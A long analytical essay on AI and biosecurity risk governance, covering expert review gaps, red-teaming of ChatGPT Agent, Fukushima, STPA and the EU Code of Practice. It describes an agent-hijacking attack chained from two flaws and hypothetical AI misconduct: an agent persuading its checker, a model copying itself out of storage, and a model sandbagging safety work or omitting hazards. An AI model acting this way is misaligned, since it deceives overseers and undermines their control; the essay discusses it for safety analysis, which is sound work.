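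OpenAI and clinicians also disagreed about the size of the problem. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. Mental health professionals told them that this may understate the risk, because 5–15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the first covers people who show signs in a given week and the second covers people who might be susceptible. But a safety team would need to plan differently for each group.

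In October 2025 OpenAI also set up a council of outside researchers on well-being. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that the members advise and pose questions, while the company makes the decisions. OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. All eight members reportedly warned that it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, but OpenAI kept working on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. In March 2026 the company shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) credits pushback from all three groups, so outsiders can't tell whether the advisers' objections alone would have been enough.

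Some of the later changes are more concrete. A Stanford psychiatrist whose lab helped to test GPT-5 praised its advice but found that it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate such conversations. By August 2026 the company had a head of mental health and well-being product policy, Sara Johansen, named in its *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). She is the closest this case comes to a named hazard owner, although OpenAI does not say whether she can stop a release. She may need that power, because in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff of severe competitive pressure and pointed them to a memo with a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

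### Two flaws that looked harmless

The American testing centre's work with OpenAI went much better. In July 2025 the centre, then called CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. Its team combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then red-teamed the released version and found two new software flaws.

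At first the team thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections would block an attack. It changed its mind after combining the flaws with a way of misleading the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user elsewhere. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

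This is the closest real counterpart to the hijacked laboratory agent, though it didn't involve biology. A cybersecurity reviewer working alone could reasonably have judged the two flaws unexploitable, based on the evidence of conventional security. An AI specialist could have known that agents are easy to mislead without knowing what these flaws added.

OpenAI had tested the product internally and the flaws remained, but it does not describe which specialists had examined what, so its account does not establish that separate reviews missed what a joint one found. The useful comparison is within CAISI's own team, which changed its assessment once it combined machine learning and cybersecurity. OpenAI also does not report how many attempts the success rate is based on, and it had an interest in presenting the partnership well. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure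 AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the team had expertise in both fields and refers readers to the companies for details of the improvements.

Responsibility was clear here because one company ran the product and everyone agrees that letting a stranger take over a user's session is a security fault. That probably explains the one-day repair better than any difference in diligence between OpenAI's security staff and the people who worked on sycophancy.

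Britain's AISI did similar work on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, with a team that knew both AI red teaming and biosecurity. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and others to further training of the classifiers that flag dangerous content, so someone at OpenAI had to work out who should handle each report. Testing the whole product rather than the model alone also revealed configuration faults that let harmful material through without triggering moderation.

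### Accidents and attacks in biology

Biologists use "biosecurity" to mean protection against theft and deliberate misuse, and "biosafety" to mean preventing accidents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that assessments of AI and biology have focused on deliberate misuse and given too little attention to accidents.

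The argument rests on three observations. Laboratory accidents are a persistent, well-documented source of harm in both illicit weapons programmes and legitimate research. AI lets more people do advanced biological work, which may increase the total number of accidents even if no single experiment becomes more dangerous. And as the work spreads beyond large institutions, more of it may be done by what GovAI calls "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the margins of the usual safety rules.

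In Active Site's trial, novices with AI did no better at laboratory tasks than novices without it. This only partly weakens the point about numbers, because a beginner whose culture fails has still handled the material and could have had an accident with it. However, GovAI presents the rise in accidents as a possibility, and confirming it would require records of actual accidents.

GovAI also gives the main reason for putting misuse first, which is that misuse is rarer than accidents but often more severe. If accidents were 100 times as common as attacks, but the average attack did 1,000 times as much harm as the average accident, attacks would account for ten times as much expected harm. Attackers can also choose the pathogen and the place, and change their plans when a safeguard stops them. This is a good argument for spending most of a pre-release test on misuse, but not for excluding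 everyone who knows about accidents, particularly as measures such as tracking dangerous materials, training staff and reporting near misses help with both. GovAI wants biosafety to support targeted work against catastrophic misuse, not to replace it.

Terminology may hide the gap. OpenAI's "Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist" deals chiefly with misuse, but a manager who saw that title on the staff list might assume that accidents were covered too. The EU Code is better, at least as written, because its CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks.

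American law does not settle who is responsible. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity, only a mixture of laws, guidance and self-governance that depends on the experiment and the organism. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* adds that oversight applies mainly to federally funded research, so the government knows little about the rest. Two White House policies from 2026 do not fully cover AI developers either. The July policy on high-risk research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries. The November policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA places duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on AI developers.

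An incident from September 2026 shows how misuse teams and biosafety officers differ in outlook. Anthropic reported that people had got around its biological safeguards and regional restrictions. It described them as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. A misuse team would want to know who they were and how they got in, while a biosafety officer would ask what they were growing and whether the laboratory could contain it.

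The same question applies to laboratories where AI runs experiments with little or no human involvement. GovAI wants physical containment standards for them, including conditions under which an experiment must halt for review. In the hijacked laboratory agent example, a security specialist and a biosecurity specialist might agree on how to keep intruders out without asking what happens if the agent makes a mistake on its own.

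### Did naming a field produce owners?

In *Cyberbiosecurity*, Murch, So and colleagues (2018) proposed a new discipline to cover the places where biology, computers, machinery and supply chains meet, almost exactly the kind of gap that the laboratory agent represents. Biosecurity had dealt with dangerous organisms and cybersecurity with computers and networks, and experts in each were generally unaware of the other's field, priorities and expertise.

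Murch and colleagues had some evidence that looking for hazards between fields was worthwhile. A team had studied a working facility that makes protein-based medicines, treating its production process, supply chain, information systems and buildings as one system. The team concluded that all four can have vulnerabilities, and more of them than one might expect. Attackers could also combine several methods. Murch and colleagues published only a top-level view for reasons of space, so readers cannot check how many of the weaknesses a single specialist would have found.

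The name caught on, and institutions followed. The Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center (BIO-ISAC), founded in 2021, collects and circulates reports of digital threats to biological industries. *Going Viral* (Ratcliff, Sage and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-day exercise that BIO-ISAC ran with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in May 2023. Several dozen people from public health, policy, cybersecurity, law and the physical sciences worked through a fictional outbreak of Nipah virus that involved hacking, leaked vaccine data and a compromised DNA sequencer. The organisers spread the different kinds of expertise across the discussion groups.

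Even so, when false stories about the vaccine began to circulate, some groups had only minor concerns that a malicious actor might be behind them, and no group recommended finding out. The overall conclusion was that, five years after the field was named, roles and responsibilities remained undefined for most aspects of preparing for and responding to digital threats. That conclusion is based on discussions among participants who worked in and around the field, as the organisers did not score anyone's decisions. BIO-ISAC also has an interest in drawing more attention to its subject.

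The federal government has a similar difficulty because it organises the protection of critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, and biotechnology cuts across several of them, including health, agriculture and industry. As a result, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Critical Biotechnology Infrastructure*, no protections are clearly designated for biotechnology as such. This is what Leveson calls a boundary area. The commission wants Congress to make the Department of Homeland Security cover biotechnology under the existing sectors rather than create a seventeenth. That would avoid adding more boundaries, but someone would still have to decide which sector is responsible for a hacked sequencer. In *BAKE*, a 2025 study of security in biotechnology products, experts were still suggesting an independent body to govern such security.

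The most direct evidence about who is responsible for these hazards comes from seven Moroccan laboratories. In *Evaluating laboratory cyberbiosecurity capacity in Morocco*, Linder, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) had the laboratories complete a self-assessment of 258 questions, 57 of them on cyberbiosecurity. Six could not confirm that cyberbiosecurity was part of anyone's job. None could confirm that they had identified the key hazards where their physical equipment connects to their digital systems, and none had an incident response plan.

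Gaps were much more common in cyberbiosecurity than in ordinary laboratory safety. At least three laboratories failed to confirm 53 of the 57 cyberbiosecurity questions (93%), compared with 76 of the other 201 (38%). Of the 14 most serious gaps, 12 concerned matters such as duties, training and plans, and two were technical.

These figures are a worst case. The researchers counted "not applicable" as a gap, and for a few questions "yes" is the worrying answer. Seven laboratories that assessed themselves cannot represent Morocco or other countries. Some leave their computer systems to a parent university or ministry, so someone may be responsible for those systems without the laboratory staff knowing. This offers little reassurance, because a technician who notices a strange reading has to know whom to call.

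Linder and colleagues explain that no one takes on the duty because biosafety officers learn to contain pathogens, computer departments protect networks, and researchers value open data. After discussing the results with one another and with Morocco's national cybersecurity authority, the laboratories agreed in writing that each should appoint a responsible official within three months. The term "cyberbiosecurity" was seven years old by then. It had given researchers a subject, a literature and eventually a questionnaire, all of which helped the laboratories see what they lacked, but any appointments resulted from the written agreement.

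### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is a useful comparison because knowledge did pass from one field to another, but the plant stayed the same. Official Japanese investigations and the International Atomic Energy Agency have reconstructed the sequence of events in detail.

The plant's owner, TEPCO, originally designed it for a tsunami of about 3 metres and raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. That year, a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Geologists were also studying the deposits that a great tsunami had left on the coast further north in 869. In 2008 TEPCO applied the government body's scenario to the plant and calculated a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 metres. The ground around the four oldest reactors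 was 10 metres above sea level.

TEPCO's managers doubted the scenario and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study it. The company gave the nuclear regulator the 15.7-metre figure on March 7, 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly 14 to 15 metres flooded the site and knocked out most of its emergency power, and three reactor cores melted. The parliamentary commission that investigated the accident called it man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government.

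By 2008, then, someone had combined the two halves of the hazard in the earlier model, the seismologists' warning and the engineers' knowledge of the site, so more specialists would not obviously have helped. TEPCO lacked a person with a duty to protect the plant while the experts were still arguing, for instance by making the electrical equipment rooms watertight. Asking a learned society was a defensible way to settle a scientific question, but it left the plant exposed in the meantime.

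TEPCO had some grounds for doubt, since seismologists disagreed about whether such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima. But the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, shut down safely. It stood almost 15 metres above sea level because its owner had taken past tsunamis more seriously. The comparison with AI is loose in one important respect, because TEPCO had years to act on its estimate, while OpenAI's testers had at most a few weeks to develop a feeling into an argument.

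### Hindsight and missing near misses

People study these cases because they know how the cases ended, and that makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose that one in ten updates to a chatbot has a serious fault, and that expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. For every 100 updates, the testers will give eight justified warnings and 27 false alarms, so a warning will be right 23% of the time. If they feel uneasy about 5% of the sound updates instead, a warning will be right 64% of the time.

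OpenAI has not published how often its testers thought a model felt off and nothing bad happened. Without that figure, outsiders cannot say how strong the warning in April 2025 was. It may have deserved more weight even at 23%, because delaying an update for a week does little harm compared with exposing hundreds of millions of people to a faulty one. The Fukushima case has the same uncertainty, since a full account would include the alarming estimates that TEPCO and other plant owners received but that were not followed by a disaster.

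Most near misses stay out of public view. The public knows about the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent because CAISI kept investigating after initially judging them harmless, and because OpenAI chose to publish the result. Outside testers often need a company's approval before they publish, and a company that never describes its failures can look safer than OpenAI, which disclosed these flaws.

GovAI proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses involving AI and biology, building on existing reporting schemes such as the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins. The registry would produce more cases, and less selective ones if laboratories trusted it enough to report embarrassing incidents. To estimate how often joint reviews find hazards, somebody would also have to count the reviews in which specialists from two fields examined a system together and found nothing.

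## Methods and rules for joining the experts' work and naming an owner

A team of specialists needs a procedure for bringing out what only some members know, because groups in the hidden-profile experiments mostly discussed what everyone already knew. The team also needs someone who has to act on what comes out. Engineers have several such procedures, but Ziosi and colleagues find that their use on advanced AI is still limited, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse a system.

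### A grid with a name in every cell

The simplest procedure is to list every pair of fields in a table. Four fields make six pairs, and a manager can assign each pair a starting scenario and an owner.

| Pair of fields | A scenario to start from | A suitable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and cybersecurity | An intruder takes over an agent that runs laboratory equipment | Head of the agent product |
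| Biosecurity and machine learning | A model deliberately does badly on a virology test | Head of pre-release testing |
| Biosecurity and social science | A strict filter drives honest scientists to a model without safeguards | Head of safeguards |
| Cybersecurity and machine learning | A model copies itself out of secure storage | Head of security |
| Cybersecurity and social science | An agent talks an employee into granting it access | Head of internal systems |
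| Machine learning and social science | An update makes a chatbot flatter vulnerable users | Head of the chatbot product |

Two specialists, one from each field, examine the cell together, and a dual specialist joins them if the company has one. If each session lasts three hours, six pairs need 36 hours of specialists' time. At $300 an hour, that costs about $10,800, far less than the salary of one more enforcement analyst.

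The owner needs the power to delay a release or withdraw a feature, which OpenAI's uneasy testers lacked in April 2025. Expertise in either field matters less and is not required. The owner also records who examined the cell and when, even if they found nothing, because a blank cell could mean either that the pair is safe or that nobody looked.

Five of the 11 possible combinations involve three or four fields, and holding a separate meeting for each would probably waste time. Instead, the owner of a pair can call in a third specialist when the first two reach a question neither can answer.

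There seems to be no published trial of such a grid on an AI model, and the argument for it rests on cases like the broken signal at the steelworks. A grid also prompts people to think only about the fields in its headings, so a company that leaves out law or economics could fill in all six cells and get no warning about either.

### Structured expert elicitation

The specialists in a session still need rules about who says what, and when. Structured expert elicitation provides them. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions separately, a facilitator circulates the anonymous answers with the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. Other versions let the experts talk between two private rounds. For one cell of the grid, a facilitator could proceed as follows:

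1. Give both specialists the same description of the model, its tools and its users.
2. Ask each to write down privately what could go wrong, and what they would need to know from the other field to judge how bad it is.
3. Have them exchange facts before either says which hazards matter most.
4. Collect private estimates of likelihood and severity, with reasons.
5. Record every hazard, including those that only one person named.

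In step 2, the question about the other field lets a virologist ask whether anyone outside the laboratory could start the equipment, which a security engineer might not think to mention.

In larger panels, anonymity protects a junior biologist who disagrees with a famous one, but it also hides each member's expertise, and groups make better decisions when they know who knows about what. The facilitator could label each answer with the writer's field and leave out the name.

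The usual ways of combining answers can also hide a boundary hazard. Suppose that seven of eight panellists put the chance of some accident at 0.1%, and the only one who understands both fields puts it at 10%. The median is 0.1%, the same as it would be without the eighth panellist, and the mean is about 1.3%. An owner who sees only these numbers would miss the most important fact, that the one panellist who understands both fields disagrees with the rest by a factor of 100. It is therefore safer to keep every hazard on the list and to investigate outlying estimates before averaging them.

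Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, developed a method of combining experts' judgements that gives more weight to those who do well on test questions with known answers. This is hard to apply to AI disasters, because there are few known answers. Results from studies such as Active Site's laboratory trial could supply some, and the virologists would have scored poorly on questions about that trial.

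Parry and colleagues' survey came close to this method, because respondents could revise their forecasts after seeing one another's. But the researchers chose the outcome, a large outbreak, in advance and asked only how likely it was, so the survey could not show whether elicitation finds hazards that nobody has listed. The EU Code mentions expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather information about a risk, but does not prescribe how to run them.

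### Probabilistic risk assessment, adapted for AI

In a nuclear power station, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate how likely each one is. This works partly because they can break the plant into pumps, valves and generators with known failure rates. An AI model has no such parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, therefore start from four broad aspects of a system:

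- **Capabilities**, such as planning or reasoning.
- **Domain knowledge**, such as what the model knows about biology or human psychology.
- **Affordances**, such as its tools and the ways other systems can reach it.
- **Impact domains**, meaning the people, institutions or parts of nature that could suffer harm.

Each aspect divides into narrower ones, down to individual hazards. The assessors then use "bottleneck analysis", in which they take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also distinguish harm caused by a system's competence at dangerous tasks from harm caused by its failures at useful ones, and they consider how risks from one aspect could interact with or amplify risks from another.

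The interaction step is the relevant one for boundary hazards, because changing one aspect at a time can miss them. Suppose an agent knows little biology and has no access to laboratory equipment. With more knowledge alone, it still can't act, and with access alone, it lacks the skill to do much harm. The danger appears only when both increase. A list of 40 aspects needs 40 bottleneck questions but has 780 pairs, so somebody has to choose which pairs to examine, and that choice again depends on who takes part.

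To find new hazards, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend drawing on assessors, subject-matter experts, stakeholders, and ideas that a language model generates and people then sift. They also suggest borrowing from established catalogues. In one example, they take phishing from a widely used catalogue of cyberattack techniques and add AI-written, personally targeted phishing under the heading of psychological knowledge. An assessor who knew only cybersecurity or only psychology might have missed the connection.

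The method deliberately favours breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors therefore estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, often spanning a factor of ten, and write down their assumptions. The bands widen quickly when specialists combine them. If a harmful pathway has three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of the whole pathway could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. This range is still useful for deciding what to study next, but it would be a weak basis for declaring a product safe.

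Wisakanto and colleagues have built a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators to apply the method. They support it by citing the record of probabilistic assessment in nuclear power and aerospace. They also argue that existing AI tests tend to stay separate from one another, which hides risks that appear only when someone combines the evidence. Both are good reasons to try the workbook, but neither shows how many additional hazards a team would find by using it.

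### Drawing the system around the model

AI models have no engineering drawing, but systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can still be applied to them because it diagrams the system in which the model works. STPA builds on Leveson's theory of accidents. Its diagrams show which controllers give instructions, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. A controller can be a manager, a security team, a program or an AI agent.

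The analysis has four stages. First, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure. Third, for each instruction in it, they ask whether harm could follow if someone fails to give it, gives it when they should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Fourth, they work out how each unsafe instruction could arise.

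Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried this on paper. The scenario, which other researchers had published, involves an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send confidential code to outsiders. Mylius picked one of six possible losses, one of 18 hazards and four unsafe instructions, and then looked for causes. They were varied:

- Security staff want to shut the agent down after an incident but lack the authority to overrule research managers under commercial pressure.
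- The agent persuades the person who checks its work to approve something suspicious.
- A bug makes a safeguard ineffective, and nothing confirms whether the safeguard worked.

The persuaded checker is a good example of a boundary hazard because, as Mylius points out, it needs both a technical condition, a channel through which the agent can address the checker, and a human one, a checker who can be persuaded. An engineer might have seen the channel only as a convenience. The powerless security staff resemble the testers at OpenAI who disliked the flattering update, but here the analyst found the weakness without waiting for an accident.

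Mylius acknowledges most of the demonstration's limits. The earlier researchers did not intend their safety case for the same scenario to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it does not prove that STPA beats current practice. Other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Mylius did not analyse a real company's system, measure the cost, or apply STPA to other kinds of threat.

The starting point matters even more for completeness. Mylius took the list of 18 hazards from an assumed earlier exercise and used STPA to find out how one of them could happen. If nobody had listed a hazard or the loss it leads to, analysts would have had little reason to look for it. An AI company that cares only about losing its code would never examine the office that has stopped checking its model's work. The definition of "hazard" also differs between methods. In STPA it is "a system state or set of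 conditions" that leads to a loss in the worst circumstances, so a team that combines methods has to agree on the meaning of this word too.

STPA needs few people. For a trial inside an AI company, Mylius proposes one or two analysts, who could learn the method in a few weeks if they already work in system safety and would then question the people who know the system and how customers use it. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services rather than the dangers of an AI model, but it is evidence against the complaint that the method is always slow and expensive. For boundary hazards, the analysts would also have to question biologists and social scientists, whom a company might not count among the people who know the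 system.

The diagram may be the most useful product. Mylius recommends it for giving people who are new to a system a shared picture of it. A virologist and a security engineer who have drawn the same diagram can at least point to the arrow that worries them.

### One cell, from scenario to owner

The cell for biosecurity and cybersecurity shows how the methods fit together. A company sells an AI agent that runs laboratory equipment. A scientist tells the agent what to make, the agent sends commands to the machines, and a biosafety officer can stop them. The two specialists begin with the instructions that start and stop a run.

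| What could be wrong with the instruction | Start a run | Stop a run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Work is late, but nothing dangerous happens | A bad run continues |
| Someone gives it wrongly | An intruder, or the agent's own mistake, starts a dangerous run | The machine halts with hazardous material exposed |
| It comes at the wrong time | The run begins before staff have closed the enclosure | The order arrives after a leak |
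| It lasts too long or too short a time | The machine keeps going after its supplies run out | The machine restarts before anyone has checked it |

Two entries in the table would be easy to miss. The first is how to stop the system safely. A security specialist usually treats shutdown as the safe response to an intruder, but a biologist knows that an abrupt stop may itself be dangerous. They need to agree on a safe way to stop before an attack, because nobody will have time to discuss it during one. The second is the agent's own mistake, which belongs in the table even though the cell began with an intruder.

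The experts then make their estimates privately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the security specialist puts the chance of a takeover at a given laboratory between 1% and 10% a year, and the biosecurity specialist puts the chance that a takeover leads to serious harm between 0.1% and 1%. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of serious harm between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 per laboratory. With 500 customers, that means an average of between one serious event every 200 years and one every two years. A range that wide would be a reason for the owner to pay for a realistic attack test before selling to more laboratories.

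The head of the agent product should be the owner, because that person can withhold the laboratory feature. The entry in the grid should state what the owner has to do and by when. For example, the company might refuse to connect the agent to equipment that lacks a physical stop switch, and require each customer to name someone who can use the switch. A different manager checks that this has happened. The entry should also list the changes that require another review, such as a new model or a new type of machine, since safeguards that were adequate for last year's agent may not be adequate for the next one.

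Part of the hazard is in the customer's building, where the AI company has no authority. The laboratory therefore needs its own hazard owner, and the contract should name both owners. Otherwise the company and its customer could each wait for the other to act, like the two departments at the steelworks.

### Can an AI model supply the missing expertise?

A small company might hope to fill the grid with an AI model instead of hiring anyone. Leading models outscore most virologists on laboratory questions and can also find software flaws, so one model could act as a dual specialist for all six pairs. Using one model would also avoid the risk that a specialist forgets to share information with another department.

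Researchers have tried AI-assisted hazard analysis on ordinary engineered systems. In *Can Large Language Models Assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber had an analyst question ChatGPT about three increasingly complex versions of a simple system, and judged that its answers could help a human analyst. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable to work without human intervention, but that a carefully designed collaboration might outperform human experts.

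These models are many generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what current ones would miss. The systems were also much easier to describe than a general-purpose AI. A closer test is Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, in which automated investigators did better when another agent pooled their findings. But the hidden objective was a hazard within machine learning, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could connect two fields.

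Mylius expects structured methods to help here, because they divide the work into small, well-defined tasks and leave a record that a person can check. A model could apply the four STPA questions to each of hundreds of instructions. Mylius also cites a 2025 paper by Graydon and Lehman, who advise treating the use of language models in safety arguments as experimental until research shows that it works.

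Shared blind spots are harder to fix than individual mistakes. Suppose a model has a 36% chance of finding a boundary hazard in one run. If ten runs were independent, at least one would find it 99% of the time. If the model misses the hazard because of something it never learned, all ten runs will fail together, and the chance stays at 36%. With real runs, the chance will fall in between. Running another company's model may add more than a tenth run of the same one, but companies train on much of the same text, so their models may share the same gaps.

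People can inherit those gaps too, because a specialist who starts with a polished list of 50 hazards may spend the whole session correcting it. An AI model's list should therefore come late, like the checklist in a SWIFT meeting. The specialists write their list first, the model adds to it, and the record shows the source of each hazard. A company could then see whether its models were finding boundary hazards or rewording familiar ones.

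### If a model held back on safety work

A model may also be able to find a hazard and not report it. The EU Code's definition of deception already covers a model that deliberately does worse when it detects an evaluation. In a hypothetical case, a model completes 16% of a set of coding tasks when its developer presents them as research into improving AI capabilities, but only 10% of matched tasks when the developer presents them as safety research.

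If the model's output did not disclose the reduced effort, the developer could easily mistake the lower score for the limit of the model's ability. The reduced effort might come from something like an ethical objection, since some safety research involves designing attacks on a company's own safeguards.

A gap on coding tasks would not establish that the model also produced worse lists of hazards. Many hazard analyses would raise no ethical doubts, but a biosecurity analysis might, because the analyst has to think through how someone could cause an outbreak. If a model quietly omits the worst scenarios, its list still looks complete, so the omission is harder to notice than a virologist's refusal to do the job.

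A company could test for this by planting known hazards in descriptions of systems and asking for the same analysis twice, labeled once as a safety review and once as product planning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need about 490 independent items under each label. A pilot with 20 planted hazards would almost certainly be too small to detect that difference.

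AI models can therefore add to a human search, especially by working through long lists of combinations, but a model's failure to find anything in a cell is poor evidence that the cell is empty. The evidence is weakest in cells that involve machine learning, where the model may be judging its own tendencies or those of a closely related model.

### What the EU Code requires of testers

Companies can adopt all these methods voluntarily. The EU Code goes further on who must do the testing. Under its Appendix 3.4, available in the Future of Life Institute's copy, each evaluation team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk it is testing, to reach a "multi-disciplinary understanding". The Code offers three indications that someone is qualified:

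- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience;
- having designed an evaluation method for that risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Teams also need enough time and access. The Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, whereas OpenAI asked its network members for five to ten hours a year. Access can include the model's internal activity, relevant training data and a version with few safeguards. The teams that found the hidden objective had the first two, and the team that failed had none of the three.

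"Multi-disciplinary" has a narrow meaning here. A team that tests for biological risk needs biology and technical skill, and a team that tests for manipulation needs social science and technical skill. If technical skill mostly means machine learning, the rule covers three of the six pairs in the grid. It does not require combining biosecurity with cybersecurity, or either with social science. It also applies only to evaluation teams, which start work after the company has decided which risks to evaluate.

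Appendix 3.5 adds independent outside evaluators, who need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. A company doesn't need them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

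The Code also reduces the secrecy that keeps testers from sharing what they find. After a model's release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. A security firm's discovery could then reach a biosecurity group in about six weeks, which is soon enough to help with the next model but slow for a hazard in a product already on sale.

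### Microsoft's objection to credentials

The drafters faced resistance on these points. The European Commission opened the last round of comments on March 11, 2025 (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, one company objected that qualifications such as a PhD favour a particular type of assessor, without any standard or evidence that such assessors do the job better. An entry in the German parliament's lobbying register identifies the company as Microsoft Deutschland, which sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on April 8 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

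Microsoft had an interest in lighter duties, but its point about evidence was reasonable. The virologists' low scores within their own specialities suggest that a doctorate does not guarantee reliable answers. People with mixed careers, such as Nielsen's dual specialists, may also look weaker on a form that asks for one advanced degree. Microsoft also noted that in a large company, a research team may design an evaluation and a security team run it. It wanted the criteria to stay optional until verifiable standards existed.

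The final Code answers most of this. It describes its qualifications as indicative, and work experience can take the place of a PhD. The other requests would have changed more:

| What Microsoft asked for | What the final Code says |
|---|---|
| Make outside evaluation optional | Companies must use it, with two exceptions |
| Take harmful manipulation off the list of specified risks | It remains one of the four |
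| Keep assessment to the model, not the systems built on it | Companies should consider foreseeable software and system design |
| Make reports on near misses voluntary | Incident reports include relevant patterns, such as data on near misses |

Microsoft argued that manipulation is hard to measure in a model alone because it depends heavily on how a product uses the model. The flattering ChatGPT update supports the premise, since OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. But dropping manipulation would have removed the only specified risk that clearly calls for social scientists. It is better to study the product with people who understand its users. Similarly, assessing only the model would have excluded the insecure software that makes the laboratory agent dangerous. As Microsoft said, the EU's AI Act places separate duties on companies that build systems from other firms' models,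 but this divides responsibility for the hazard between two companies.

### Audits and accreditation in the United States

An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits could help ensure that each hazard has an owner, because an auditor can ask for that person's name and for proof that they acted. Whether auditors notice a hazard that the company has overlooked will depend on their own expertise. A firm of accountants and software engineers could confirm that a company followed its biosecurity procedure without noticing that the procedure ignores hijacked equipment.

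In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse to decide who is fit to audit AI companies. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so a company could no longer choose the auditor it expects to be most lenient. They compare this with car crash tests and with the auditing of public companies, where an independent board accredits the auditors.

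Their claim that safety assurances rely "entirely" on companies and the testers they select goes too far, since government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested many models. But those institutes depend on voluntary access, so the underlying concern is sound. The proposal is also in tension with Garcia and Siegel Singh's worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, because the clearinghouse would put auditors under direct government oversight. They think agencies can still oversee private auditors even with less independence.

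Microsoft's objection also applies to accreditation. If the clearinghouse sets standards before anyone knows what makes a good auditor, it could shut out unusual candidates and approve mediocre ones with the right certificates. It could gather evidence on what makes a good auditor by giving applicants a test system with planted hazards, some of which span two fields. Control over assignments would be even more valuable for boundary hazards, because the clearinghouse could send a biosecurity auditor and a security auditor to a company together, which neither auditor's firm could arrange alone.

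### Does any rule require an owner for hazards between fields?

The EU Code comes closest. Its Measure 8.1 defines four responsibilities, which companies assign across up to five levels, from the board to outside auditors.

| Responsibility | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
| Owning the risks | Executives such as the head of research or product, and managers under them |
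| Supporting and monitoring the owners | A chief risk officer, or another executive who does not run research or products |
| Checking that the arrangements are adequate | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

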